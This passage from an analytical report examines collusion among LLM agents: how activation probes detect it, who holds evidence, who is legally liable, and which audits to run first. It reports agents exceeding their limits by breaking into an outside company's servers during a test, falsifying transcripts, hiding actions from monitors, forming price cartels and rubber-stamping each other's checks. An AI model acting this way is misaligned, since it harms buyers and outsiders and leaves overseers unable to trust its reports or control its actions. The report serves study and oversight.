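A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more collusion. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe caught 24% of attempts. The chain would then have 10 false alarms and two or three true ones. About one alarm in five would be real, but the probe would miss about three quarters of the collusion.

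The chain could also run the monitor only on orders it already has reason to suspect. Suppose a price check flags 200 overpriced orders, including all 10 collusive ones. The monitor would still catch four or five of the collusive orders but raise only about two false alarms, assuming it is no more likely to misjudge an overpriced honest order than any other honest order.

Watching the same agents over time could help even more. If a pair colludes in ten episodes in a row, a monitor that catches 45% of colluding episodes has a 98% chance of raising at least two alarms, compared with 0.4% for an honest pair. This assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful, because a pair that often coordinates honestly might trigger it repeatedly. Rose and colleagues propose accumulating evidence in a similar way but have not yet tested it at scale.

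### Who holds the evidence

Whether an auditor can use any of these methods depends on who has the messages and who runs the model.

| Victim | Messages | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Those its own agents send and receive, with their prompts | Only if it runs the model itself or the provider helps |
| User | Usually only the conversation with their own assistant | None |
| Third party | Usually none | None |
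| Overseer | All of them inside the developer; outside it, whatever the developer or deployer shares | Usually only inside the developer |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of an advisory firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its prompts, logs and records of the assistant's actions, but can't examine the model. The model's provider can check the model's activations and training data. Unless the firm or the provider cooperates, an outside regulator sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs and has to guess at the cause.

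They also point out that activations exist only briefly and that companies rarely store them. An auditor can sometimes recompute them by running the saved text through the same model, as Mohsin and Rahman did when they deleted the instructions. This requires the complete text, including the prompts, and the exact version of the model. Providers sometimes update models without telling customers, so a deployer that may want this analysis should record the version along with the messages. The saved text must also be genuine, and the altered transcripts in the OpenAI incident show that an auditor can't assume it is.

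Permission to examine a model's internals is a bigger obstacle than cost. Mohsin and Rahman ran their whole study on two ordinary graphics cards, using models whose weights anyone can download. For leading commercial models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to internals as "currently highly limited", and even basic access depends on the developer's discretion. Developers have a real security concern: *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations can help someone reverse-engineer a model. It suggests letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

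A provider could go further and run the probe itself, then pass on only the scores. The hotel chain would have to trust the provider, but it could test the service with cases whose answers it knows, including agents that had refused to collude. Dealings between companies would still be hard to audit, because NARCBench's methods combine information from every agent in the group. If the chain's agent and the supplier's agent run on different providers' models, neither provider has both sets of activations.

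*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that auditors who can't examine a model's internals might negotiate for more data or computing power instead. This could work well for an auditor who wants to rerun agents under different conditions. It would help much less with the silent attempts on Mohsin and Rahman's committees, because extra copies of the public discussion would not contain the private deal.

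A buyer who paid €214 for a mattress can't see the sellers' messages or their models' activations. A regulator might obtain the messages, but they might show no sign of collusion if the agents had only matched each other's prices. The AI companies that run the sellers' models would have the activations. Those companies don't share directly in the profits of a mattress cartel, so they may have less reason than the sellers to refuse a regulator's request, although the sellers are their customers. Even with their help, the regulator would be relying on probes that nobody has shown to work on tacit price collusion.

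## Who is legally liable in each case

A victim who proves that two agents coordinated still has to find a company or a human to hold responsible, because the agents are not legal persons and own nothing. No single law covers collusion. A cheated deployer would mostly rely on contract law, a user on consumer law, a buyer on competition law and a deceived regulator on rules about false statements. Lawmakers wrote many of these rules for humans who know what they are agreeing to, so a victim's proof tends to fail when no human knew about the coordination.

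### A supplier that gained from a disloyal agent

Suppose the hotel chain finds emails in which its purchasing agent agreed to stop asking for rival quotes in return for instant confirmations. The chain still owes €214 for each mattress it bought, unless it can find a reason to undo the deal. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human looked at the terms.

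If a supplier bribes a human buyer, the buyer's principal can usually recover the bribe, cancel the contract and claim its losses from the supplier, because a human agent owes its principal a duty of loyalty. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not a legal agent. A tool owes no duty of loyalty, so a supplier that colludes with an AI buyer can't be liable for helping it breach one.

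The law also normally treats a principal as knowing whatever its agent knows. If the chain's human buyer knew that the price was padded, the chain would struggle to argue that the supplier had deceived it. The adverse-interest exception stops the agent's knowledge from being attributed to the principal when the agent acted solely for its own purposes or someone else's. The exception does not apply against an outsider who dealt in good faith.

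If a court treats the purchasing agent as a tool, the chain may not need the exception, because only the chain's human staff can know things on its behalf. If a court instead applies agency law by analogy, the exception may not help much, because the agent bought mattresses the chain needed and so was hardly acting *solely* for another purpose.

Contract law is more promising because a company can break a contract without intending to. The chain could make each supplier promise to keep the agents' messages, refund any overcharge, and have its sales agent offer the chain's agents nothing beyond the written terms. If the overcharge were €14 on each of 500 mattresses, the refund would be €7,000. Without these terms, the chain would look for a false statement, such as a sales agent's claim that €214 was its lowest price. American courts often let a buyer cancel a contract over an important false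 statement, even if nobody lied on purpose. But there may be no false statement if the two agents just settled into a convenient routine.

When one deployer owns all the colluding agents, such as a purchasing agent and the agent that checks its orders, the deployer can seek compensation only from the companies that supplied them. Software licences often limit what a supplier has to pay, so the deployer may have to bear the loss itself.

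### What an assistant tells its user

Users have an easier case because they can often base a claim on what the company told them, without proving that any agents colluded. In the Air Canada case, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally well to a shopping assistant.

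Consumer law is often stricter still, because in the EU, the United States and Australia a business can break the rules on misleading practices without meaning to mislead anyone. The law firm Lander & Rogers warns that companies offering shopping agents must make sure any claims about how the agents choose, such as that they pick "good value" products, are true. In a similar case that did not involve an LLM, an Australian court in 2022 ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million because it had presented offers as the best deals while its ranking algorithm favoured booking sites that paid it more.

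A shopper who lost €50 on a mattress because of a hidden €20 commission could rely on the same reasoning. She would only have to show that the company's claims were misleading, whether the bias came from a contract or from an understanding between two agents. But she is unlikely to sue over €50, and in the United States only the government can enforce the federal ban on deceptive practices, so users there have to rely on state laws or wait for a regulator. Britain's competition and consumer authority, the CMA, has begun using new powers to enforce consumer law directly. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) reports that the first investigations under these powers cover eight businesses.

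If the company made no claims about loyalty, the shopper's case is weaker. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took hidden commissions from the lenders. It held that the dealers were pursuing their own interests and owed the customers no duty of loyalty, so the commissions weren't bribes. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the commission made up 55% of the total cost of the loan. By the same logic, a company that advertises an assistant as working only for its user takes on more liability than one that calls it a sales assistant.

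The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps users less than it appears to. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

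However, the directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. If colluding agents recommend a faulty heater that burns down a flat, the owner may have a claim, but someone who pays €50 too much for a sound mattress they recommended has no claim under the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

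EU data protection law may cover some leaks. A user's spending limit is personal data. A company that lets its assistant reveal the limit to a seller may have to compensate the user, unless the company can show it wasn't responsible. The user would still need to prove what the leak cost.

### Buyers have to prove an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with cooperation. Neither prohibits a high price as such. In August 2025, a US appeals court restated the rule that competitors who watch each other and knowingly behave alike don't violate section 1 unless they have agreed to do so (FindLaw, *Gibson v. Cendyn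 Group, LLC*). Linklaters' *Agentic AI* describes a similar rule, that purely parallel conduct is not itself unlawful.

Agents that agree in writing, as Anthropic's did on minimum prices, have plainly made an agreement of some kind, but it is less clear that their companies are parties to it. If two human sales managers had written the same messages, both companies would be liable even if their directors had banned such contact. No court appears to have decided whether companies are also liable when their software colludes without being told to.

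Two European judgments from 2016 suggest how a court might approach this. In *Eturas*, more than thirty Lithuanian travel agencies used one online booking system. The system's administrator messaged them to announce a 3% cap on discounts, which the software then applied. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the scheme unless it had objected, reported it or acted differently. But proof that the message was sent was not enough to show that an agency had read it. If a rival's proposal arrives in the inbox of an AI sales agent that no human supervises, a court would have to decide whether the company has read it, and ruling that it hasn't would give companies a reason not to monitor their agents' messages.

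The other case, *VM Remonts*, concerned a consultant who used one bidder's figures to prepare offers for its rivals. The court held that a company is liable for an outside contractor's conduct if it directed the contractor, knew of the plan, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A company's liability for its own employees is much broader, so the outcome may depend on whether a court compares a pricing agent to an employee or to a contractor. Even under the contractor rule, a company that deploys pricing agents in late 2026 would have trouble arguing that a cartel was unforeseeable, since many experiments have produced one.

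The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated an invitation to fix prices as an unfair method of competition, even if the competitor ignores it. That could cover the vending agent that told a competitor about its next price increase. *The robots are coming* (McCormick and White, 2026) discusses reports of agents proposing a cartel on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. To act on such a post, an authority would have to find out whose agent wrote it, whether a human had prompted it, and whether the agent's owner sells anything.

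Tacit collusion is the main gap in liability. If each mattress maker gives its own agent access to public prices and tells it to maximise profit, and the agents learn to match each other at €214, there may be no message or shared supplier to serve as evidence of an agreement. Addleshaw Goddard expects competition authorities to struggle with such cases for lack of an agreement or concerted practice. The buyers lose €130,200 a year in overcharges, the same as they would with an explicit cartel. Under US law, they could claim three times that amount, or €390,600, if they could prove an agreement, but they get nothing without one.

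### When competitors share pricing software

A court has more to examine when competitors use the same pricing software. Claimants usually allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the software company is the hub and its connection to each competitor is a spoke. They must also show a rim, which is an understanding among the competitors themselves. Two US appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about hotels that used software from the same company, Cendyn.

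| | *Gibson*, Las Vegas | *Cornish-Adebiyi*, Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate software licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed to fix prices through the software |
| Confidential data | No allegation that one hotel's data affected another's recommendations | Allegedly pooled to recommend prices to competitors |
| Outcome | Dismissed, August 2025 | Allowed to continue, July 2026 |

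Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the two decisions are largely compatible because the Atlantic City guests alleged facts that were missing in Las Vegas, including that the hotels accepted the software's recommendations about 90% of the time. But the Las Vegas guests also quoted Cendyn's advertising of a 90% acceptance rate, so that difference is smaller than it looks. The kind of claim and the pooling of data seem to have mattered more. The Las Vegas guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, so the appeals court never ruled on whether the hotels had agreed with each other.

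According to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*, the Atlantic City guests also alleged that room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. Casino hotels make money from guests who gamble, so raising rates while occupancy fell would make sense only if each hotel expected the others not to undercut it. The court also held that the guests didn't have to explain how the software worked before they had access to it.

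The guests still have to prove all this. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026 (Law360, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*), but Goerlich, Powell and colleagues think the Atlantic City ruling might lead to Supreme Court review (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, 2026).

In the largest dispute, renters sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, and about fifty of the largest American apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group), notes that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who was right. The case shows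 that such claims can be expensive to defend, but it sets no precedent on whether the landlords had agreed to anything.

The US Justice Department settled its own case against RealPage in November 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the deal stops RealPage from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. ProPublica adds that RealPage must remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reports that a court approved a separate settlement with the landlord Greystar in March 2026. But *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government was still defending the RealPage deal in court in May.

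These remedies concern the exchange of confidential data, but LLM agents can keep prices high without it. In most of the pricing experiments, they did so by reading prices that everyone could see.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers public data as well. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence a price, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* points out that this requires at least two users, which would exclude a tool that one seller built for itself. The definition might well include an ordinary LLM that several competitors use to set prices.

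But using a common algorithm is unlawful only as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the prices it recommends. Two mattress makers that independently choose the same model have done neither. *AB 325 and SB 763* (Adams James, Ohana and Smith) describes the conspiracy provision as banning what the law already banned. The practical change is that a claimant no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is an open question whether this easier standard applies in federal courts.

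An early test began in June 2026, when drivers sued petrol station owners and franchisors solely under California law. ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* says the drivers allege that the stations handed pricing to a common algorithm and gained access to confidential information through it. Because the allegations include access to confidential information, even a win for the drivers might not settle how the law treats agents that use only public prices.

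### Break-ins that no human intended

A company whose computers were attacked can prove a wrong more easily than a buyer who paid €214. Hugging Face could show that intruders entered its servers and took data, but intent would be harder to prove. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised. OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. If employees had written this, it would be strong evidence against them. But there is no sign that any human at OpenAI wanted the break-in, so to find intent a court would have to treat a program's reasoning as the company's state of mind, which would be a large step in criminal law.

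A victim can also sue under the US Act if it lost at least $5,000, but it has to prove the same kind of intent. Negligence is a better claim. The victim would have to show that the deployer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused damage. Two facts would help a claimant. OpenAI's staff had already identified an unauthorised message board in June and let the test continue. And according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company had switched off its usual safeguards, including monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox. The article argues that whoever removes known safety measures is responsible for what follows.

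OpenAI could still argue that evaluators have to switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and that nobody could have foreseen this particular attack. Courts are also reluctant to award damages when a defendant's negligence has cost a stranger only money, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time and rebuilding systems. Not every victim wants to sue, either. Hugging Face's chief executive credited OpenAI's cooperation, and his company has since joined OpenAI's access programme for cyber defence.

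Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that it was careless or that the harm was foreseeable, so the law doesn't make it automatically liable.

### Reports that are false, or never made

Giving false information to the US government is a crime only if a person does so knowingly and willfully. If agents alter their transcripts, and a developer's staff believe the results and the company passes them on to a regulator, nobody has committed this crime. The False Claims Act, which applies when a company charges the government money, is somewhat broader because it also covers reckless disregard for the truth. Now that METR has documented falsified transcripts, a contractor that relied on an agent's own account of its work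 without checking it might find it harder to claim that it had been careful.

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects a developer whose own agents deceived it, but may not protect one that is deceived again.

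Rules on record-keeping could help an overseer detect the deception. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. However, a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. The hotel chain's checking agent would also probably fall outside the high-risk category, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Even where the rules apply, agents could falsify what goes into the logs.

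Developers of advanced models must also report some incidents, or soon will have to.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Treatment of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | In force | Without undue delay | Excludes testing before a model reaches the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | For deception, excludes evaluations designed to elicit it |
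| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Broadly follows California |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill in Congress | 15 days | Excludes all structured testing |

The exclusion in the EU Act could matter in a case like the July incident, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. California's SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, so deception during that test isn't excluded. But SB 53 requires developers to report deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could reasonably conclude that some altered transcripts didn't meet that standard.

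The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the opposite weakness. It would require a report whenever an advanced model concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, even if nobody was hurt. That describes collusion against an overseer quite well. But the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* therefore suggests that the incident credited with spurring the bill may fall outside it. The draft dates from 13 July, though, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so its drafters probably didn't have the incident in mind.

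A lawyer could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents had left OpenAI's network. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers weren't part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

Some exclusion is sensible because evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour and might test less if they had to report every deceptive answer. A better exclusion would cover only behaviour that stays within the test and that the evaluators can still observe. Developers would then have to report agents that reach an outsider's computer or falsify the test's records. Congressman Lieu's office describes the bill as a way to learn from failures instead of hearing about them only afterward, but the current wording would leave out some of the most informative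 ones.

### Whose agent was it?

Idowu and colleagues argue that investigators can rarely trace emergent coordination to particular agents, let alone to particular training episodes, and call this the attribution problem. They worry that companies will therefore face penalties for behaviour they never programmed. They also note that a developer could evade a ban on one model by changing it slightly and renaming it.

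Courts can avoid much of this by looking for the responsible company instead of the responsible agent. A victim of the July attack wouldn't need to know which agent wrote a command, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. A company that is itself liable remains liable even if it renames its model. When several companies take part in a cartel, US law lets a buyer recover the whole amount from any one of them. The buyers with a claim for €390,600 could collect it all from a single mattress maker.

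It is harder to divide responsibility between the company that deployed an agent and the one that developed it. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, prompts that stressed profit led to higher prices, and the deployer writes the prompt. But Anthropic traced the cartels in the vending-machine tests to how it had trained its models, which a merchant using Claude could hardly have known. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists the division of responsibility as an open question, along with whether a developer or user should have expected harm from the way its agent interacted with someone else's. Because the victim can identify the deployer more easily, it makes sense for the victim to claim from the deployer, and for the deployer to recover from the developer if a flaw in the model caused the harm, but this works only if the contract between the two companies allows it.

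### Should deployers pay even when nobody was at fault?

Under strict liability, a deployer would pay for harm its agents caused even if it had been careful, much as employers pay for their employees' wrongs, while under fault-based liability it would pay only if it had neglected a reasonable precaution. The OECD suggests a fault-based approach may apply, with firms responsible for negligent deployment or a lack of safeguards.

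Suppose an agent test has a 5% chance of breaking into an outsider's system and causing €100,000 of damage, and better isolation would reduce that chance to 2%. The isolation prevents €3,000 of expected damage, so a deployer would be negligent not to buy it for €2,000. If it costs €4,000, a deployer would skip it under either fault-based or strict liability. If the break-in then happened, the victim would bear the loss under the fault rule, but the deployer would have to pay under strict liability. This also gives the deployer a reason to run fewer risky tests.

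Strict liability works less well for prices. It removes the need to prove fault, but a court still has to identify a wrong. A mattress maker that charges €214 after looking at its rivals' websites has done nothing unlawful if a human set the price. If it were liable because an agent set the price, it would owe damages for exceeding a competitive price that nobody knows exactly. Some honest sellers would have to pay too, and others would stop using agents that might have lowered their prices.

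A fault rule is hard for victims to use because they must show what a reasonable deployer would have done, usually from records that the deployer holds. There is also little agreement yet about which precautions work. The CMA suggests that companies consider explicit anti-collusion constraints when an LLM sets their prices, and stress-test the wording of prompts. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated markets, however, a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. A company could follow that part of the CMA's advice, cite the ban as proof of care, and still overcharge its customers.

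### Or should the law redefine an agreement?

A third option is to count some tacit collusion as an agreement, or to prohibit pricing methods that lead to it. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban certain pricing algorithms. According to MLex, a speaker named Walters argued at an antitrust forum in March 2026 that even an algorithm serving a single company can create antitrust risk if it ends up stabilising prices. New York has partly adopted this approach for rents. Its law treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that coordinates between them.

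The American legal scholar Donald Turner objected to this in 1962. Sellers in a small market can't help noticing each other's prices, and he thought a court couldn't sensibly order them to ignore them. If two petrol stations face each other across a road, it is unclear what a judge could tell either of them to do differently.

This objection is weaker for software, because a regulator could require an agent not to punish price cuts and then test a copy of it. But in the replay experiments, only some agents punished price cuts. Others kept prices high without punishing, so a definition based on punishment would miss them. A definition based on high prices alone would include sellers whose costs had risen, as well as GPT-5 nano's confused sellers.

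In Britain, the CMA says it can use a market investigation to remedy harmful coordination without establishing that the companies had any common understanding. For example, it might order sellers to stop publishing their prices in a form that only competitors' software reads. Buyers wouldn't recover what they had already overpaid, but the CMA could bring prices down without accusing an innocent company of conspiracy.

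For break-ins, strict liability seems the best of these rules, because the wrong is obvious and the deployer chose the test. For tacit collusion on price, market-wide orders are probably fairer than damages until somebody can reliably distinguish a cartel from independent sellers. Users and deployers need contracts that define what an agent may do, and records of its actions, more than they need a new theory of liability.

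### Letting the first to report go free

Competition authorities discover many cartels because one member confesses. Under leniency programmes, the first company to report usually pays no fine, and those that follow get smaller reductions. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel.

Suppose a mattress maker discovers that its agent has been fixing prices by email. It faces a fine of $F$ if it keeps quiet and the cartel comes to light, which happens with probability $q$. Keeping quiet would earn it a further $G$ in cartel profit. If the first to report pays no fine, reporting is the better choice when

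$$qF > G$$

If the fine is €1 million and the further profit is €200,000, the maker should report when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. That chance includes the risk that a rival will report first, so one maker's suspicion can push the others to confess. The chance could be higher still because AI companies may have logs of every conversation, which a whistleblower might read.

Authorities have started to adapt these programmes. The CMA recently made leniency available for exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it offers up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel. In its settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage similarly agreed to cooperate in the case against property managers that used its software.

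Leniency for companies that confess to collusion works badly if they don't know what their agents are doing. A maker that never reads its agents' emails has nothing to confess, and if ignorance also protects it from liability, it has a reason not to look. Authorities would have to combine leniency with some penalty for failing to check. Even then, leniency wouldn't deter tacit collusion that is lawful, because companies don't need immunity for lawful conduct. Immunity from fines also usually leaves buyers free to sue, so a company that confesses can still face large claims.

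Idowu and colleagues suggest offering leniency to the agents as well. The first agent to report a collusive pattern, with its logs, would keep its score while the others lost theirs, and later reports would earn less. In principle, this gives every agent a reason to report the others. But in the July incident, hardly any agents considered telling a human, and some gave up their own scores to help the others. An agent might also invent a conspiracy to earn the reward, so a deployer should reward only reports that other records confirm.

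There is no comparable programme for companies whose agents deceive an overseer. The AI Kill Switch Act would count voluntary disclosure as a factor when setting penalties, which could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. This is weaker than immunity and applies only to violations of the bill's own rules, such as missing a reporting deadline. A developer that finds falsified transcripts from an old test, which no law requires it to report, would gain little legally by disclosing them. Disclosure would also provide evidence for a negligence claim to anyone the agents had harmed.

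## Which evaluations and audits to run first

Nobody can check every group of agents for every kind of collusion, so regulators, deployers and developers have to choose which checks to run first. Sorting cases by victim is useful only if it helps them make that choice.

### The argument for auditing by victim

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence of a loss lies in different places depending on who lost.
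2. The people who hold the evidence have different reasons to look at it.
3. The law gives them different duties to keep records and report what they find.
4. So one audit can't serve all four kinds of victim.

Different victims usually have different evidence of harm, such as a hotel chain's order records or a mattress buyer's receipt. The July attack on Hugging Face was an exception, because the same transcripts and messages showed what OpenAI's evaluators, OpenAI itself and Hugging Face had each lost.

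Motives differ more reliably. If only the mattress makers can look for their own cartel, better detection tools won't help buyers much. Motives can also conflict within one organisation, such as when evaluators want an accurate test result and their managers want to release the model on time.

The legal premise is the weakest. Consumer law, competition law and incident-reporting rules do give companies different duties, but these vary by country and lawmakers keep changing them. Basing a lasting system of audits on them would be unwise.

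The conclusion also goes a little too far, since one team with access to everything could look for all four kinds of loss. It would need a different baseline for each and several different tests, because planting faulty orders to test a checking agent doesn't help detect a cartel. But if the hotel chain commissions the audit, it will want to know whether its purchasing agents overpay, and probably won't ask whether its booking agents overcharge guests. The premises therefore support having different parties commission the audits more strongly than using different auditors.

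### Should audits follow causes instead?

One could argue that auditors should look for whatever makes agents collude, since a single cause can harm several victims. In the July incident, closing one shared channel would have protected the deployer, the overseers and third parties.

Training can also be a common cause. OpenAI thinks it partly explains why the agents in July worked together. An agent that readily drops its own task for a group's might do so no matter whom the group harms. Anderson argues that adding an LLM grader to watch for bad behaviour won't solve the problem if the behaviour still earns a high reward, because the agents may learn to hide it.

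A developer testing a new model also can't know yet who will use it or whom it might harm, but can already search for causes on a large scale, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In four incidents during hacking tests, Claude models had broken into real systems because a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as severe. These incidents weren't collusion, but the same method would work for finding a shared channel between agents, without guessing which outsiders were harmed.

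People who find the cause of a problem may not see why it matters. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff identified an unauthorised message board and let the test continue. If they had asked who is harmed when agents share work in a test of individual ability, the answer would have been their own evaluators.

Removing a cause of collusion can also shift the loss to someone else. This may have happened when Anthropic dropped the training behind Claude's cartels, which perhaps made Claude easier to cheat. A developer that checked only whether the cartels had gone would miss this shift.

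Outsiders often can't see what causes an overcharge. Mattress prices might stay at €214 because of how the makers worded their prompts, how a developer trained the model, or what data the makers share. A regulator can measure the overcharge before it knows which of these caused it.

Developers control the training and the test environment, so they should begin with the causes of collusion. Regulators, consumer organisations and deployers should begin with its victims. Whoever finds a cause should then check for all four kinds of loss, including those nobody has complained about.

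### A score for each case

To choose between cases, an auditor can multiply the likely loss by the chance that nobody with a motive to act would find it:

$$R = L \times u$$

$L$ is the expected loss per year, so a 10% chance of losing €1 million counts as €100,000. The other factor, $u$, differs from the chance that the collusion stays secret. Every member of a cartel may know about it, but their knowledge doesn't reduce $u$ because they all profit.

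Suppose a public authority has four cases to choose from. All the numbers are invented.

- Purchasing agents overpay suppliers throughout the hotel trade. The likely loss is €1,000,000, but hotels look for overcharges, so $u$ is only 10% and the score is €100,000.
- Shopping assistants steer users towards more expensive mattresses. The likely loss is €200,000 and $u$ is 70%, for a score of €140,000.
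- Mattress makers' agents keep prices up. The likely loss is €300,000 and $u$ is 80%, for a score of €240,000.
- Checking agents approve each other's work without reading it. Repeating the checks would cost €50,000 and $u$ is 80%, for a score of €40,000.

The authority would start with the mattress makers and end with the checking agents. The hotels have by far the largest loss but come third, because they will probably find it themselves.

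### When the checkers fail

These scores assume that the checks work. If the checking agents are colluding, the hotels are much less likely to notice that they overpay, and the authority may be relying on false records too. Let $p$ be the chance that the checks have failed, and $u_i'$ the value of $u_i$ for each of the other three cases if they have. The score for the checking agents becomes

$$R_O = L_O u_O + p\sum_i L_i\,(u_i' - u_i)$$

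The sum is the extra loss that would go unnoticed. It counts only towards the checking agents' score, because repairing the checks would make all of it visible again.

Suppose failed checks raise $u$ to 90% in each of the other cases. This hides a further €800,000 of the hotels' loss, €40,000 of the users' and €30,000 of the mattress buyers', or €870,000 in total. If the probability $p$ that the checks have failed is 30%, this adds €261,000 to the checking agents' score, raising it from €40,000 to €301,000. That moves them from last place to first, as would any $p$ above about 23%.

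Almost all of the increase comes from the hotels. The authority could ignore the hotels' loss only because somebody would normally discover it. Mattress buyers had little chance of discovering the cartel, so a failed check harms them less. An overseer therefore deserves the most attention where people rely on it most, which isn't necessarily where collusion is most common.

An independent record can reverse the order again. If the hotels also compared their payments with their suppliers' books, failed checks might raise the checking agents' $u$ only to 20%. Their score would then be €91,000, which would return them to last place.

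### Problems with the score

The score leaves out an audit's cost and chance of success. Suppose test shoppers cost €20,000 and have a 50% chance of exposing the biased assistants, while a cartel investigation costs €150,000 and has a one-in-three chance of success. On average, the shoppers would uncover €3.50 of hidden loss for every euro spent, and the investigation about €0.53. An authority with a small budget should send the shoppers first, even though the cartel has the higher score. It should keep the cartel investigation on its list, because buyers can't do that investigation themselves.

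An auditor can sometimes measure $u$. If the hotels agree to a test and catch 18 of the 20 padded orders the authority plants, 10% is a reasonable estimate. For hidden steering by assistants, the e-book experiment suggests that $u$ is above 70%, since only 14.6% of people noticed any bias. But those who notice may not act, as OpenAI's response in June showed, so an estimate of $u$ based on a victim's motive to act can be too low.

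The likely loss is much harder to estimate for rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a €1 billion loss counts as €1 million, as much as the entire loss in the hotel trade. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it counts as only €100,000. Nobody knows the chance of a disastrous break-in or a badly mistaken safety test well enough to choose between those figures. It makes more sense to run the cheap tests for such cases regularly, whatever the score.

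Checking the overseers first makes sense because planting faults and comparing records takes little effort, and every later audit uses those records. Test shoppers and price screens can follow. Large deployers can mostly monitor their own purchasing once someone has confirmed that their checks work.

### Who should commission each audit

The person who has a reason to look should usually commission the audit, unless their loss is too small to justify the cost.

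| Victim | Who holds the evidence | Who has a reason to look | Fitting test | Who should commission it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The deployer, and the other side's deployer if there is one | The deployer | Planted faults and a change of partner | The deployer, through staff who don't run the agents |
| User | The company behind the assistant | Users, though each loses little | Identical test shoppers with different sellers' agents | A consumer authority or organisation |
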